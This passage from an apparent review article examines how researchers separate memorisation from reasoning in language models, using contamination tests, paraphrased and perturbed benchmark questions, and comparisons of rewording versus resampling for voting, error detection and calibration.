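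With greedy decoding, up to ten copies made little difference, but around 100 copies raised the models' scores to nearly the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. The scores they list for both versions are between 0 and 0.04%, or at most about two problems in 5,000. The models had memorised the solutions so literally that they failed even when only the wording changed.

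Resampling gave a different result, which depended on the temperature. The contaminated models' scores stayed about the same up to a temperature of 0.56, so a tester who drew answers at 0.5, as Tan and colleagues did, would have found the models reliably right about competition mathematics. At a temperature of 1, the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of about 40, to roughly the level of uncontaminated models.

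The length of the solutions helps explain the collapse. In the largest model, trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. If every token carries the same risk of an error, the model never recovers from one, and 55% of recitations are still correct after 100 tokens, then the risk is about 0.6% per token and only 0.55⁴ ≈ 9% will still be correct after 400. A model that had learned to solve the problem might correct the error or reach the answer another way.

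Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum", which goes further than their evidence. Models with little or no contamination lost about half their score at a temperature of 1, but their scores were almost zero to begin with. The experiment has no model that can solve these problems without memorising them, so we don't know how much such a model's score would fall over 400 tokens. The rewording result has the same limitation. Models this small couldn't do competition mathematics at all, so the experiment could hardly have shown a model that had memorised some solutions and also learned something from them.

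### Comparing the words of the samples

The final answers can't show whether a model has memorised 72 or worked it out, but the working in the samples might. A model that can halve will probably explain itself in slightly different words each time, while one that has memorised the problem repeats the solution it has stored. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) turned this idea into a test for contamination called CDD. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, checked the test on models with known training data. It works like this:

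1. Take the model's greedy answer to a question and 50 more answers at a temperature of 0.8.
2. Cut every answer to 100 tokens. For each sample, count how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the greedy answer.
3. Work out the share of samples that need no more than five such edits.
4. If the share is above a threshold, conclude that the model has trained on the question.

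Sela further trained Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 300 GSM8K problems, plus one, five or ten copies of each of another 100. Sela then checked whether the test could distinguish those 100 problems from 100 that the models hadn't been trained on. For some models, Sela trained all the parameters. For the others, Sela used LoRA, a method that takes less computation, leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small addition to them.

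These are the results for the largest model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the results of a rival test based on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text of the question.

| What the training could change | Copies | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small addition (0.19% of parameters) | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| Small addition | 10 | 51% | 78% |
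| Larger addition (5.9%) | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Larger addition | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| All parameters | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All parameters | 10 | 96% | 100% |

CDD worked only when heavy training had made the model reproduce its training text. In one of the repeated problems, Martha has 18 crayons, loses half of them and buys 20 more, which leaves her with 29. The model with the small addition had trained on ten copies of this problem, yet it answered 42 with greedy decoding and 38 in a sample. The fully trained model wrote out the original solution word for word both times. Both models were contaminated, but the contamination would not have raised the first model's score. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a related distinction, due to Magar and Schwartz, between memorising a test item and exploiting it, since a model can store an item without using it to answer.

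Another of Sela's examples shows what recitation can look like in a model's working. In the problem, Roger buys a house for $100,000 and pays 20% down, and his parents pay 30% of what remains, so he still owes $56,000. In one sample, a contaminated model wrote that 20% of 100,000 was 200. It then wrote that 100,000 − 200 was 80,000, and continued to the correct answer. Actually calculating the second step would have given 99,800. A program that marks only final answers would count this solution as correct, but a person reading the working would see the mistake at once.

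CDD can miss even heavy contamination. On MATH problems, it was right only 51% of the time for a fully trained model whose training data included ten copies, while perplexity was right 98% of the time. But perplexity requires the model's token probabilities, which a tester can't always get. CDD might also wrongly flag problems that weren't in the training data, because a strong model that consistently sets out its working in one way might produce near-identical samples for them. The models tested were too weak at arithmetic to show whether this happens.

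### Knights and knaves

The models above had either memorised the solutions or learned almost nothing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, studied a case where a model could both memorise and reason. Their puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight."

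The easiest place to start is Jacob's statement. If he is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If he is a knave, his statement is false, so the two men differ and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, so Jacob is a knave. If the last word of Oliver's statement is changed from "knave" to "knight", the reasoning about Jacob's statement still holds, but it now follows that Jacob is a knight. The change alters the answer but not the method, like changing a number in an arithmetic problem.

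A program generated the puzzles, their solutions and the altered versions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on 1,000 puzzles of each size from three to eight people, and on 200 two-person puzzles. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles with eight people, so a newly generated one was almost certainly not in a model's training data.

They measured memorisation with this score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

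The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 36 of those 90 after one statement in each is changed. Its consistency ratio is 36/90 = 0.4, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54, which means it solved 54 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form. The measured scores on eight-person training puzzles were around 0.5.

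Occasional slips also raise the score. If a model solves any version of a puzzle with probability p, and its errors are independent, the score will be p(1 − p) even if it has memorised nothing. For p = 0.8 that is 0.16. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so slips alone can't explain a score of 0.5 unless the altered puzzles are harder, and the researchers designed the changes to keep the difficulty about the same. Among the five- and eight-person puzzles the model solved, it also solved the altered version more often when the original puzzle was new than when it had trained on the original.

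The scores were lower when the researchers only reworded the puzzles, by giving the characters unusual names or reordering the statements. A model trained on a puzzle could often still solve it after these changes, but not after the researchers changed a statement. Testing with rewordings alone would have understated how much these models relied on memory.

The memorisation score can also be high for reasons other than memory of a particular puzzle. When the researchers switched the roles so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero, and Llama 3 8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models kept assuming knights are honest. A model could have learned that assumption from other text without memorising any of the puzzles.

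The most useful result is that the models' memorisation scores rose during training, while the share of solved puzzles that they lost after a change fell. Both can happen because the score multiplies the share of puzzles solved by the share of those lost after a change. Suppose a model first solves 30% of its training puzzles and loses 80% of those after a change, for a score of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Later it solves 95% and loses half, for a score of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The score has nearly doubled, but the share of all puzzles that the model can solve in both forms has also risen, from 6% to 47.5%.

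The models also improved on puzzles they couldn't have memorised. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no working, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from near zero. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person, perhaps because the rest of each answer was often right. In a similar test on five-person puzzles, GPT-4o mini didn't improve when every training answer contained an error, but it did when no more than half of them did.

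So memorising its training examples is not evidence that a model hasn't learned the concept. A model can also become more skilled while forgetting examples it had memorised. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave their contaminated models further training on ordinary MATH problems, the heavily contaminated ones became worse at predicting the test solutions. Yet in 14 of 17 conditions, this training made models better at predicting solutions to problems with changed numbers. The models were apparently learning some mathematics while forgetting the answers, but on the original test alone, the training would have looked harmful.

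Xie and colleagues took one greedy answer per puzzle, so we don't know how resampling would have affected accuracy on the memorised puzzles. They did take a vote over 40 samples from GPT-4o mini before fine-tuning it. This raised its accuracy from 63 to 74% on two-person puzzles, but only from 42 to 43% with three people and from 1 to 2% with eight.

### Facts learned in one wording

Unlike a puzzle, which has a method to learn, a birthday can only be remembered. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can recite someone's birthday without knowing it.

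For "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1, Knowledge Storage and Extraction", Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. One begins, "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained small models from scratch on the biographies until the models could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them the question-and-answer format, and tested them with the same kinds of questions about the other half.

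The results depended on how many ways the training text had presented each person:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in its own order | 96.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person could continue Anya's life story but couldn't say where she was born when asked. They did best on birth dates (33% correct), which always came straight after the person's name.

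To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li probed the models for the facts at different points in a biography. With a single version of each biography, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the text was about to name it. The model seemed to have linked the employer to all the preceding sentences together, as if it had learned that someone born on that date who went to that university must work there. With five varied biographies per person, a probe could find nearly every fact as soon as the model had read the person's name.

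Resampling the opening of a biography would very likely have produced the same birth city every time, and only asking for the city in different words exposed the problem. The rewording test measures what we want here, because knowing a fact largely means being able to state it however someone asks. Learning a concept such as halving requires more, since the model must also apply it to numbers it hasn't seen.

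When Allen-Zhu and Li wrote several biographies for only some of the people, the models became better at answering questions about the others too. When they included the questions and answers for half of the people in the original training, instead of saving them for later, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Whether a model can use what it has memorised therefore depends partly on the rest of its training.

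### Training on reworded test questions

If several wordings make a fact easier to use, they might also make the answers to a benchmark easier to use. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite test questions, then trained other models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals. In the problem about Janet's ducks, for example, "eats three for breakfast" became "consumes three of them for her morning meal".

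| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

On GSM8K and MMLU, the prompts included five solved examples when the models were tested before the training and none afterward, but that difference can't account for gains of this size. In three MMLU subjects, Yang and colleagues ran the standard search for copied text, which looks for shared runs of ten words. It found most or all of the exact copies but none of the paraphrases. A second language model that compared likely pairs found nearly all of the paraphrases.

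A model can therefore pass a rewording test because it has trained on rewordings. A paraphrase written to detect memorisation may be no further from the training text than the original question. We also can't tell from these scores whether the Llama models had learned any arithmetic, because the test used the same numbers and answers as their training data.

Training on test questions should help a model less when their content changes than when only their wording does. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about images. The researchers deliberately trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on test questions, which were paraphrased in some cases. On versions with altered meaning, these models' performance dropped by up to 46%, while a model that hadn't been trained on the test questions did about as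 well as before.

Changing a problem's numbers is an imperfect safeguard, because the training data may contain the same problem with other numbers. Yang and colleagues found such a pair within GSM8K itself. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The father's and brother's ages now add up to 43 + 7 = 50. A training problem has the same structure, except that Diane is 16 and the relation holds when she turns 30, so the answer is 46 + 1 = 47. Yang and colleagues worry that a model could memorise this kind of solution and fail on anything less familiar, and they leave open whether such a pair counts as contamination. Learning from Diane's problem how to solve Emil's would be useful learning in a pupil, but to find out how far it went, a tester would need to change a condition as well as the numbers.

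Training a model on paraphrased questions doesn't always enable it to answer the originals. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models built for studying memorisation, added paraphrased MMLU questions to a model's pretraining data, but the model failed the original questions. The paper suggests that a handful of contaminated examples is too few for a model to generalise from. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models on the whole set of reworded MMLU questions 16 times. To recall what it has memorised when the wording changes, a model seems to need either this concentrated practice or the varied repetition that Allen-Zhu and Li used.

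A tester can also remove most of the question. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that solved a problem in its original wording and in a paraphrase, then gave the right answer with full working when the prompt contained only a few keywords. The researchers see this as recall that had looked like generalisation. This is only one problem, and a good solver can sometimes guess the question from keywords. But if someone removed the number 48 from the Natalia problem and the model still answered 72, that would be hard to explain except as recall.

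A single failure on a paraphrase is weak evidence of memorisation when the training data are unknown. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases in which models failed on the original wording but succeeded on a paraphrase. A model that had only memorised the benchmark should mostly succeed on the original wording and fail on the paraphrase. If both patterns are about equally common, chance or general sensitivity to wording is a better explanation than contamination.

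### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of these models were small, and several learned the test questions during brief fine-tuning. A benchmark question may appear only once among the trillions of tokens used to train a large commercial model, which is then trained much further.

The evidence on facts has held up best in larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion parameters and 20 million invented people, and cite another group's confirmation on Llama 7B. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) relies on earlier findings that small models trained on such biographies store and use knowledge much as large ones do. But those findings are about recalling separate facts, and they don't show to what extent a large model remembers solutions rather than calculating them.

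The number of copies a model needs is unlikely to carry over to larger models. The models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study needed around 100 copies before their scores jumped, whereas *Hubble*, whose models have up to 8 billion parameters, found the first signs of memorisation after a single copy. In the first study, a given number of copies helped larger models more, but longer training on fresh text also reduced that advantage more readily in larger models. These two effects oppose each other, and we can't tell from models of this size which would be stronger in a model a thousand times larger. Sela likewise warns against extending the results on CDD to larger models, and the method's inventors reported good results on models with 7 billion parameters.

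The finding that a model can be trained to pass a rewording test probably applies to larger models too, since they can store more questions and are better at recognising them in other words. The opposite finding, that a paraphrase exposes a model that has memorised the answers, is much less safe to extend to larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues' models scored almost nothing on reworded problems because they could answer only from memory. A large model that has memorised the answer to the Natalia problem can also halve 48 and add the result to 48, so it will still answer 72 if a paraphrase fails to trigger the memory.

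## Studies that vary wording and sampling together

One answer per wording isn't enough to separate the effect of the wording from chance, so a few studies have collected many answers to each wording, or run both the rewording and resampling tests on the same questions. Their conclusions differ on whether a change of wording is just another source of chance.

### Forty answers to each wording

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase problems from GSM8K and then solve each version 40 times at a temperature of 0.7. On one problem, the model got 2 of 40 answers right in the original wording and all 40 right in the paraphrase. Paraphrasing raised the solve rate by more than 25 percentage points in 11.7% of cases and lowered it by more than 25 points in 13%.

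Having only 40 samples per wording explains very little of this. If both wordings have the same true solve rate p, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/40), which is largest, at 11 points, when p is 50%. Even then, a gain of more than 25 points and a loss of more than 25 points would each occur by chance in only about 1% of cases.

The paraphrases are a bigger worry, because some of the published examples changed the meaning of the problem, and Zhou and colleagues report no check for this. In one problem, Howie buys two cupcakes each for himself, his teacher and 25 classmates, which makes 54. The paraphrase leaves out how many each person gets. With that wording, the solve rate fell from 80% to 25%, and the most common answer became 27, which is one cupcake each.

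A paraphrase can also make a problem clearer. In one problem, Jenna has four roommates, the electricity costs $100 a month, and the task is to find what each roommate pays in a year. The expected answer, $240, assumes that Jenna pays a share too. GPT-3.5 usually answered $300, dividing correctly but among four people instead of five. A paraphrase saying that Jenna lives with four other people and that they split the bill raised the solve rate from 15% to 95%.

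Other pairs are harder to fault. In one, the problem is to find the probability that a whole number from 1 to 100 is divisible by 2 but not by 3. The paraphrase uses the word "chance" and makes a few similar changes. The solve rate rose from 25% to 80%. Zhou and colleagues picked these examples because the change was large, so the examples don't show what share of the large changes came from faulty or clearer paraphrases.

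The researchers propose summarising a model's sensitivity with the Variance of Variations, which is the variance of the solve rates across a problem's original wording and eight paraphrases, averaged over all problems. This is the between-wording variance without the correction for a limited number of samples. Expressed as a standard deviation, it was 20.6 points for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K.

How much of that is chance depends on how many answers each solve rate is based on, which the description of the measure doesn't specify. If the true solve rate is 80% in every wording, chance alone will produce a standard deviation of about 6 points with 40 samples per wording and about 18 points with five. In their main experiment, the researchers split 40 samples evenly across eight paraphrases, so each got five. The measure could therefore reflect mostly real differences between wordings or mostly chance.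 The counts of large gains and losses are safer evidence because they are based on 40 answers to each version.

### Voting over several wordings

In that experiment, Zhou and colleagues tried to turn the sensitivity to wording into an advantage. Ordinary self-consistency takes a vote over 40 answers to the original question. Their version takes a vote over 40 answers spread evenly across several paraphrases, so it needs no extra solutions, though the model also has to write the paraphrases. These are GPT-3.5's scores on 300 GSM8K problems, in percent:

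| Where the 40 samples went | Plain paraphrases | Guided paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| One paraphrase | 72.2 | 77.9 |
| Two paraphrases, 20 each | 76.0 | 80.5 |
| Four paraphrases, 10 each | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| Eight paraphrases, 5 each | 79.3 | 80.2 |

For the guided paraphrases, the prompt included eight earlier paraphrases that had each raised a problem's solve rate by at least 30 points. Finding such paraphrases requires problems with known answers. The plain paraphrases are more informative. A single one did worse than the original, but eight together did better, so the benefit must have come from mixing the wordings.

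For example, suppose one wording of the Natalia problem leads a model to answer 24 in 60% of samples and 72 in the rest, while seven other wordings lead it to answer 72 in 80%. A vote over 40 answers to the first wording will usually return 24. With five answers to each of the eight wordings, 72 will get about 30 of the 40 votes. Zhou and colleagues found another reason bad paraphrases did little harm. These paraphrases mostly scattered the model's answers, so no single wrong answer gained many votes.

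The gain from 76.3% to 80.2% amounts to about 12 problems. The paper also reports a much larger gain on "hard" problems, from 24.5% to 40.6%, but it defines these as problems with a solve rate of 50% or less in the original wording. A vote on the original wording gets all the remaining problems right by definition, so the new method cannot improve on those. The figures imply that the new method solved about 15 more of the hard problems and got three or four of the others wrong.

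More randomness might have had the same effect as new wordings. To check, the researchers raised the temperature of the ordinary vote from 0.7 to 0.9 and then to 1. On about 63 algebra problems, a quarter of the AQuA set, its accuracy was 68% at the first two temperatures and 64% at the last. Voting over guided paraphrases had gained 2.8 points on AQuA, which is fewer than two problems in 63, so the check was too small to rule out a similar gain from raising the temperature.

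The method also helps little when a model already solves nearly every problem. GPT-4 got 98 of 100 GSM8K problems right with either kind of vote.

### Errors that survive resampling

When a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question, voting over those answers can't correct the error, but rewording the question might expose it. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" It answered no and gave 7 and 13 as divisors. It answered no again when the question was repeated, though one answer gave the divisors as 7 and 19. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it answered yes, which is correct.

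To compare the two tests, the researchers start from an answer that may be false. For resampling, they draw ten more answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. For rewording, GPT-3.5 writes ten equivalent questions, discards any that it judges to have changed the meaning, and answers each once. It then compares each new question and answer with the original pair. It has to compare the pairs as a whole, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" Each comparison gives d = 0 if the two pairs agree and d = 1 if they don't. The scores are averages:

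resampling score = (1/n) Σ d_i

rewording score = (1/(k × n)) Σ d_ij

Here n is the number of answers to each question, and k is the number of rewordings. In the published example, the false answer about 3691 scores 0 on resampling and 1 on rewording, so only rewording flags it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on four sets of questions. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column adds answers from a second model, Guanaco-33B.

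| Questions | Resampling | Rewording | Rewording and a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 | – |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 | – |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

Every question in each of the first two sets has the same right answer, which makes the results less decisive than they look. All 500 numbers in the first set are prime, so the false answers to detect all say "no" and the true ones all say "yes". A model that knows nothing about primes and answers yes to every reworded question would contradict every false answer and agree with every true one, for a perfect score of 1. If half the numbers were composite, the same model would contradict the true answers about those numbers and agree with the false ones, and its score would fall to 0.5.

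GPT-3.5 may well have behaved a little like this. On a version of the set that contained only false answers, resampling flagged 48.2% of them and rewording flagged 93.2%, so the new wordings made the model say yes far more often. There is no obvious reason why writing "the number 3691" would help a model find factors, so a shift in its bias seems more likely. The questions about senators have the opposite problem, because the right answer is always no. In one published example, the model answers the reworded questions by saying that it lacks access to recent information and knows of no such senator. Habitually answering this way would produce nearly perfect detection even if the model knew nothing about senators.

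The other two sets don't have this flaw. They contain open questions with many different answers, and the researchers marked GPT-3.5's answers by hand. Rewording improved the AUROC by about 0.07 on both. With GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, the gains were between 0.05 and 0.08. These gains are much smaller than those on prime numbers, but they are better evidence that rewording reveals errors that resampling misses.

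The second model helped on HotpotQA but not on Natural Questions. On a set containing only false answers about senators, it reduced the share detected from 97.0% to 85.6% because it often declined to answer.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Zhang and colleagues' comparison is also roughly fair in how much computation each test used. According to *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), the computation that methods like these need depends mostly on how many times the tester calls the model. Both tests used ten answers, though rewording needed further calls to write and check the new questions. Zhang and colleagues found little benefit beyond about five rewordings and suggest using two to four.

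A stricter test asks whether the agreement between answers works as a probability. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, had three small models answer multiple-choice questions in ten wordings, always with greedy decoding. If seven of the ten answers are B, the method answers B with 70% confidence. The researchers compared this with the probability that the model itself gave to its answer to the original question. They measured both the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. These are the results for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge:

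| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, always 100% confident | 74.2% | 0.500 | 0.517 |
| Original question, model's own probability | 74.2% | 0.741 | 0.503 |
| Ten longer, more detailed rewordings | 60.2% | 0.847 | 0.509 |

Agreement across wordings separated right answers from wrong ones better, but the model also got more answers wrong. Across the three models and three sets of questions, rewording had a better AUROC than the model's own probability in all nine cases and a worse Brier score in seven. A tester can avoid most of these extra errors by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to decide how much to trust it, as Zhang and colleagues did.

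Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from rewordings that changed the question, as Yang, Chen and Pitas suspect. In one of their examples, the original question asks which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the options include saliva in the mouth and enzymes in the stomach. The longer version asks which organ or region does this "through enzyme secretion", which seems to point away from saliva.

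Yang, Chen and Pitas also compared rewording with random sampling. They report that greedy decoding with rewording gave the best balance between accuracy and calibration, as measured by the Brier score. Their models, like those of Zhang and colleagues, date from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

Newer work confirms that it is hard to get useful variety from a single wording. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) finds that random sampling often produces duplicates, especially when answers are short. It recommends beam search, which keeps track of several of the most probable continuations. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher temperatures generally gave more varied answers but didn't consistently improve the detection of false answers.

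Researchers also combine rewording and resampling. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses paraphrases together with five repeated answers, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists both rephrasing and temperature as ways to get more diverse responses. To choose between them, a tester needs to compare the methods using the same number of model calls for each, including the calls that write the paraphrases.

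### When rewording works like temperature

Yang, Chen and Pitas offer a theory of why agreement across wordings can stand in for a probability. Suppose a model is choosing between only two answers, 72 and 24, and the raw score of 72 is higher by g. When the model samples at temperature T, the probability of 72 is:

1/(1 + exp(−g/T))

With g = 1 and T = 1, this is 73%. Now suppose the model decodes greedily, but each rewording shifts the gap between the scores by a random amount. The model answers 72 whenever the gap stays above zero. If the shifts average zero and follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one) with scale s, the share of wordings that produce 72 is:

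1/(1 + exp(−g/s))

The formula is the same, with s in place of T. Yang, Chen and Pitas prove the case where s = 1, in which agreement across wordings equals the model's own probability. More generally, more drastic rewordings act like a higher temperature. In the case they plotted, for Mistral-7B, the shifts came close to the assumed distribution.

Rewording and resampling measure different things, for two reasons. First, the shifts in score caused by rewording may not average zero, since all the rewordings might favour the same wrong answer. Second, a given wording shifts the scores in the same direction however often the tester repeats it, whereas a model that samples makes a new draw each time.

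### Does consistency come with competence?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two prompt wordings, two or four solved examples, three levels of added clutter and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

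Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across combinations of model and dataset. The researchers conclude that a model becomes consistent once it has mastered a task, and that measuring robustness separately may deserve less attention.

Some of this link is automatic, because correct answers to the same question agree. The researchers therefore compare consistency with a baseline that treats each answer as an independent draw. For a model that is right 96% of the time, the baseline is 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. On the film reviews, the models scored 95% to 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions, far above the baseline.

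However, the baseline assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the other 10. Its accuracy is again 96%. It will almost never be consistent on the 10 harder questions, so its consistency will be about 90%, even though every answer is an independent draw and the wording has no effect. Beating the baseline shows that a model's errors cluster in certain questions, which is unsurprising. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers could have run a single configuration 24 times and compared its consistency with the consistency across the 24 different configurations.

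The results also contain exceptions to the rule. The open models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. The paper also draws on an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which scores a model's robustness by how little its marks vary, so a model that almost always fails gets a high robustness score. On the financial questions in that benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, at 0.63.

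Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also argue that changes to the prompt act as arbitrary noise. They used an analysis of variance to check whether any kind of change affected average accuracy. Neither the paraphrase nor the temperature significantly affected it on any of the six datasets, and the few significant effects of other changes were tiny. But results on individual questions can change even when the average stays steady, as Hua and colleagues found with their prompt templates.

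The study is also a weak test of rewording because it used only one paraphrase for each dataset. That paraphrase was a template for all of the dataset's questions, so it appears to have changed only the instructions, not the questions.

### Two attempts to divide up the variance

Two other studies from 2026 measured the effects of prompts and sampling separately, on tasks with no correct answer. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and drew 100 responses to each from every model. A program rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted them. The table shows how much of the variance came from each source:

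| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The remainder comes from prompts that affected some models more than others. Prompts had over three times as much influence on originality as sampling, but most of them were not rewordings. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Only four of the ten were minor variations, such as new phrasing or spelling mistakes, and these produced about the same originality scores as the basic prompt. If the researchers had used only those four, the share due to prompts would surely have been much smaller.

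The figure for sampling also depends on the measure used. Each response's originality score was the average over all its ideas, and a typical response had nearly 50. Averaging removes much of the randomness, so the scores of single ideas would vary far more from one sample to the next. The number of ideas isn't an average, and sampling had eight times as much influence on it as the prompt did. The study also used only one object, so we don't know how the shares would change for a brick or a paper clip.

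Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international survey of values to 12 models. For each model and question, they calculated two standard deviations, one across ten random seeds with the same prompt and one across 30 prompts. They added the two and divided by the standard deviation between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt)/σ_models

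A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from each other. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where the models gave enough answers. In those cases, a researcher who asks a model once can't reliably say how its values differ from those of other models.

The 30 prompts varied the instructions before the question, not the question itself. The model had to answer, for example, as a typical person, an average individual or a world citizen, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Most people would expect their own answer about abortion or trust to stay the same under such changes, but "a typical person" and "a world citizen" don't describe quite the same respondent.

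We can't tell from the study whether wording or sampling matters more. The open models answered the repeated prompt at a temperature of 1 but the 30 different prompts at 0, so changing the temperature for the repeated prompt would change the balance. The commercial models ran at their default settings, except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers treated as deterministic and gave a seed variation of zero. GPT-4o gave one randomly sampled answer to each of the 30 prompts, so sampling variation is probably included twice in the sum. Adding standard deviations also gives a higher total than combining them as variances. If each standard deviation is 0.6 times the spread between models, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, while combining them as variances gives 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound on the noise, so some of the 49 cases might fall below 1 if the variances were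 combined instead.

### Where the studies agree and clash

The large effects that Zhou and colleagues found seem to contradict the claim that wording is arbitrary noise, but the conflict is only over single questions. Large gains and losses were about equally common, so they would mostly cancel out in an average, and an analysis of variance like the one by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues might have found almost nothing in the same data. For single questions, the repeated samples support Zhou and colleagues. A paraphrase that produces 40 correct answers out of 40, when the original produced 2, has a repeatable effect, even if nobody can predict which paraphrase will help.

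The studies that compare the two tests directly agree that rewording a question can reveal something that resampling the answer doesn't. Rewording gained a few points in voting and 0.05 to 0.08 in AUROC on open questions, so its advantage is modest when the questions aren't all alike. All of this evidence comes from models released by 2023, and faulty paraphrases may have contributed to the gains.

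It is less clear whether the effect of wording fades as models improve. GPT-4's solve rates on GSM8K varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 16.2 for GPT-3.5 when both used guided paraphrases, which fits the idea that models become more consistent as they master a subject. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, however, GPT-4 varied more than GPT-3.5, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points compared with 15.6. A model that solves nearly every problem has little room to vary, so low variation on an easy benchmark doesn't show that wording no longer affects it. A much better test would be to repeat the 40-sample experiment with a current model, checked paraphrases and problems that the model solves about half the time.
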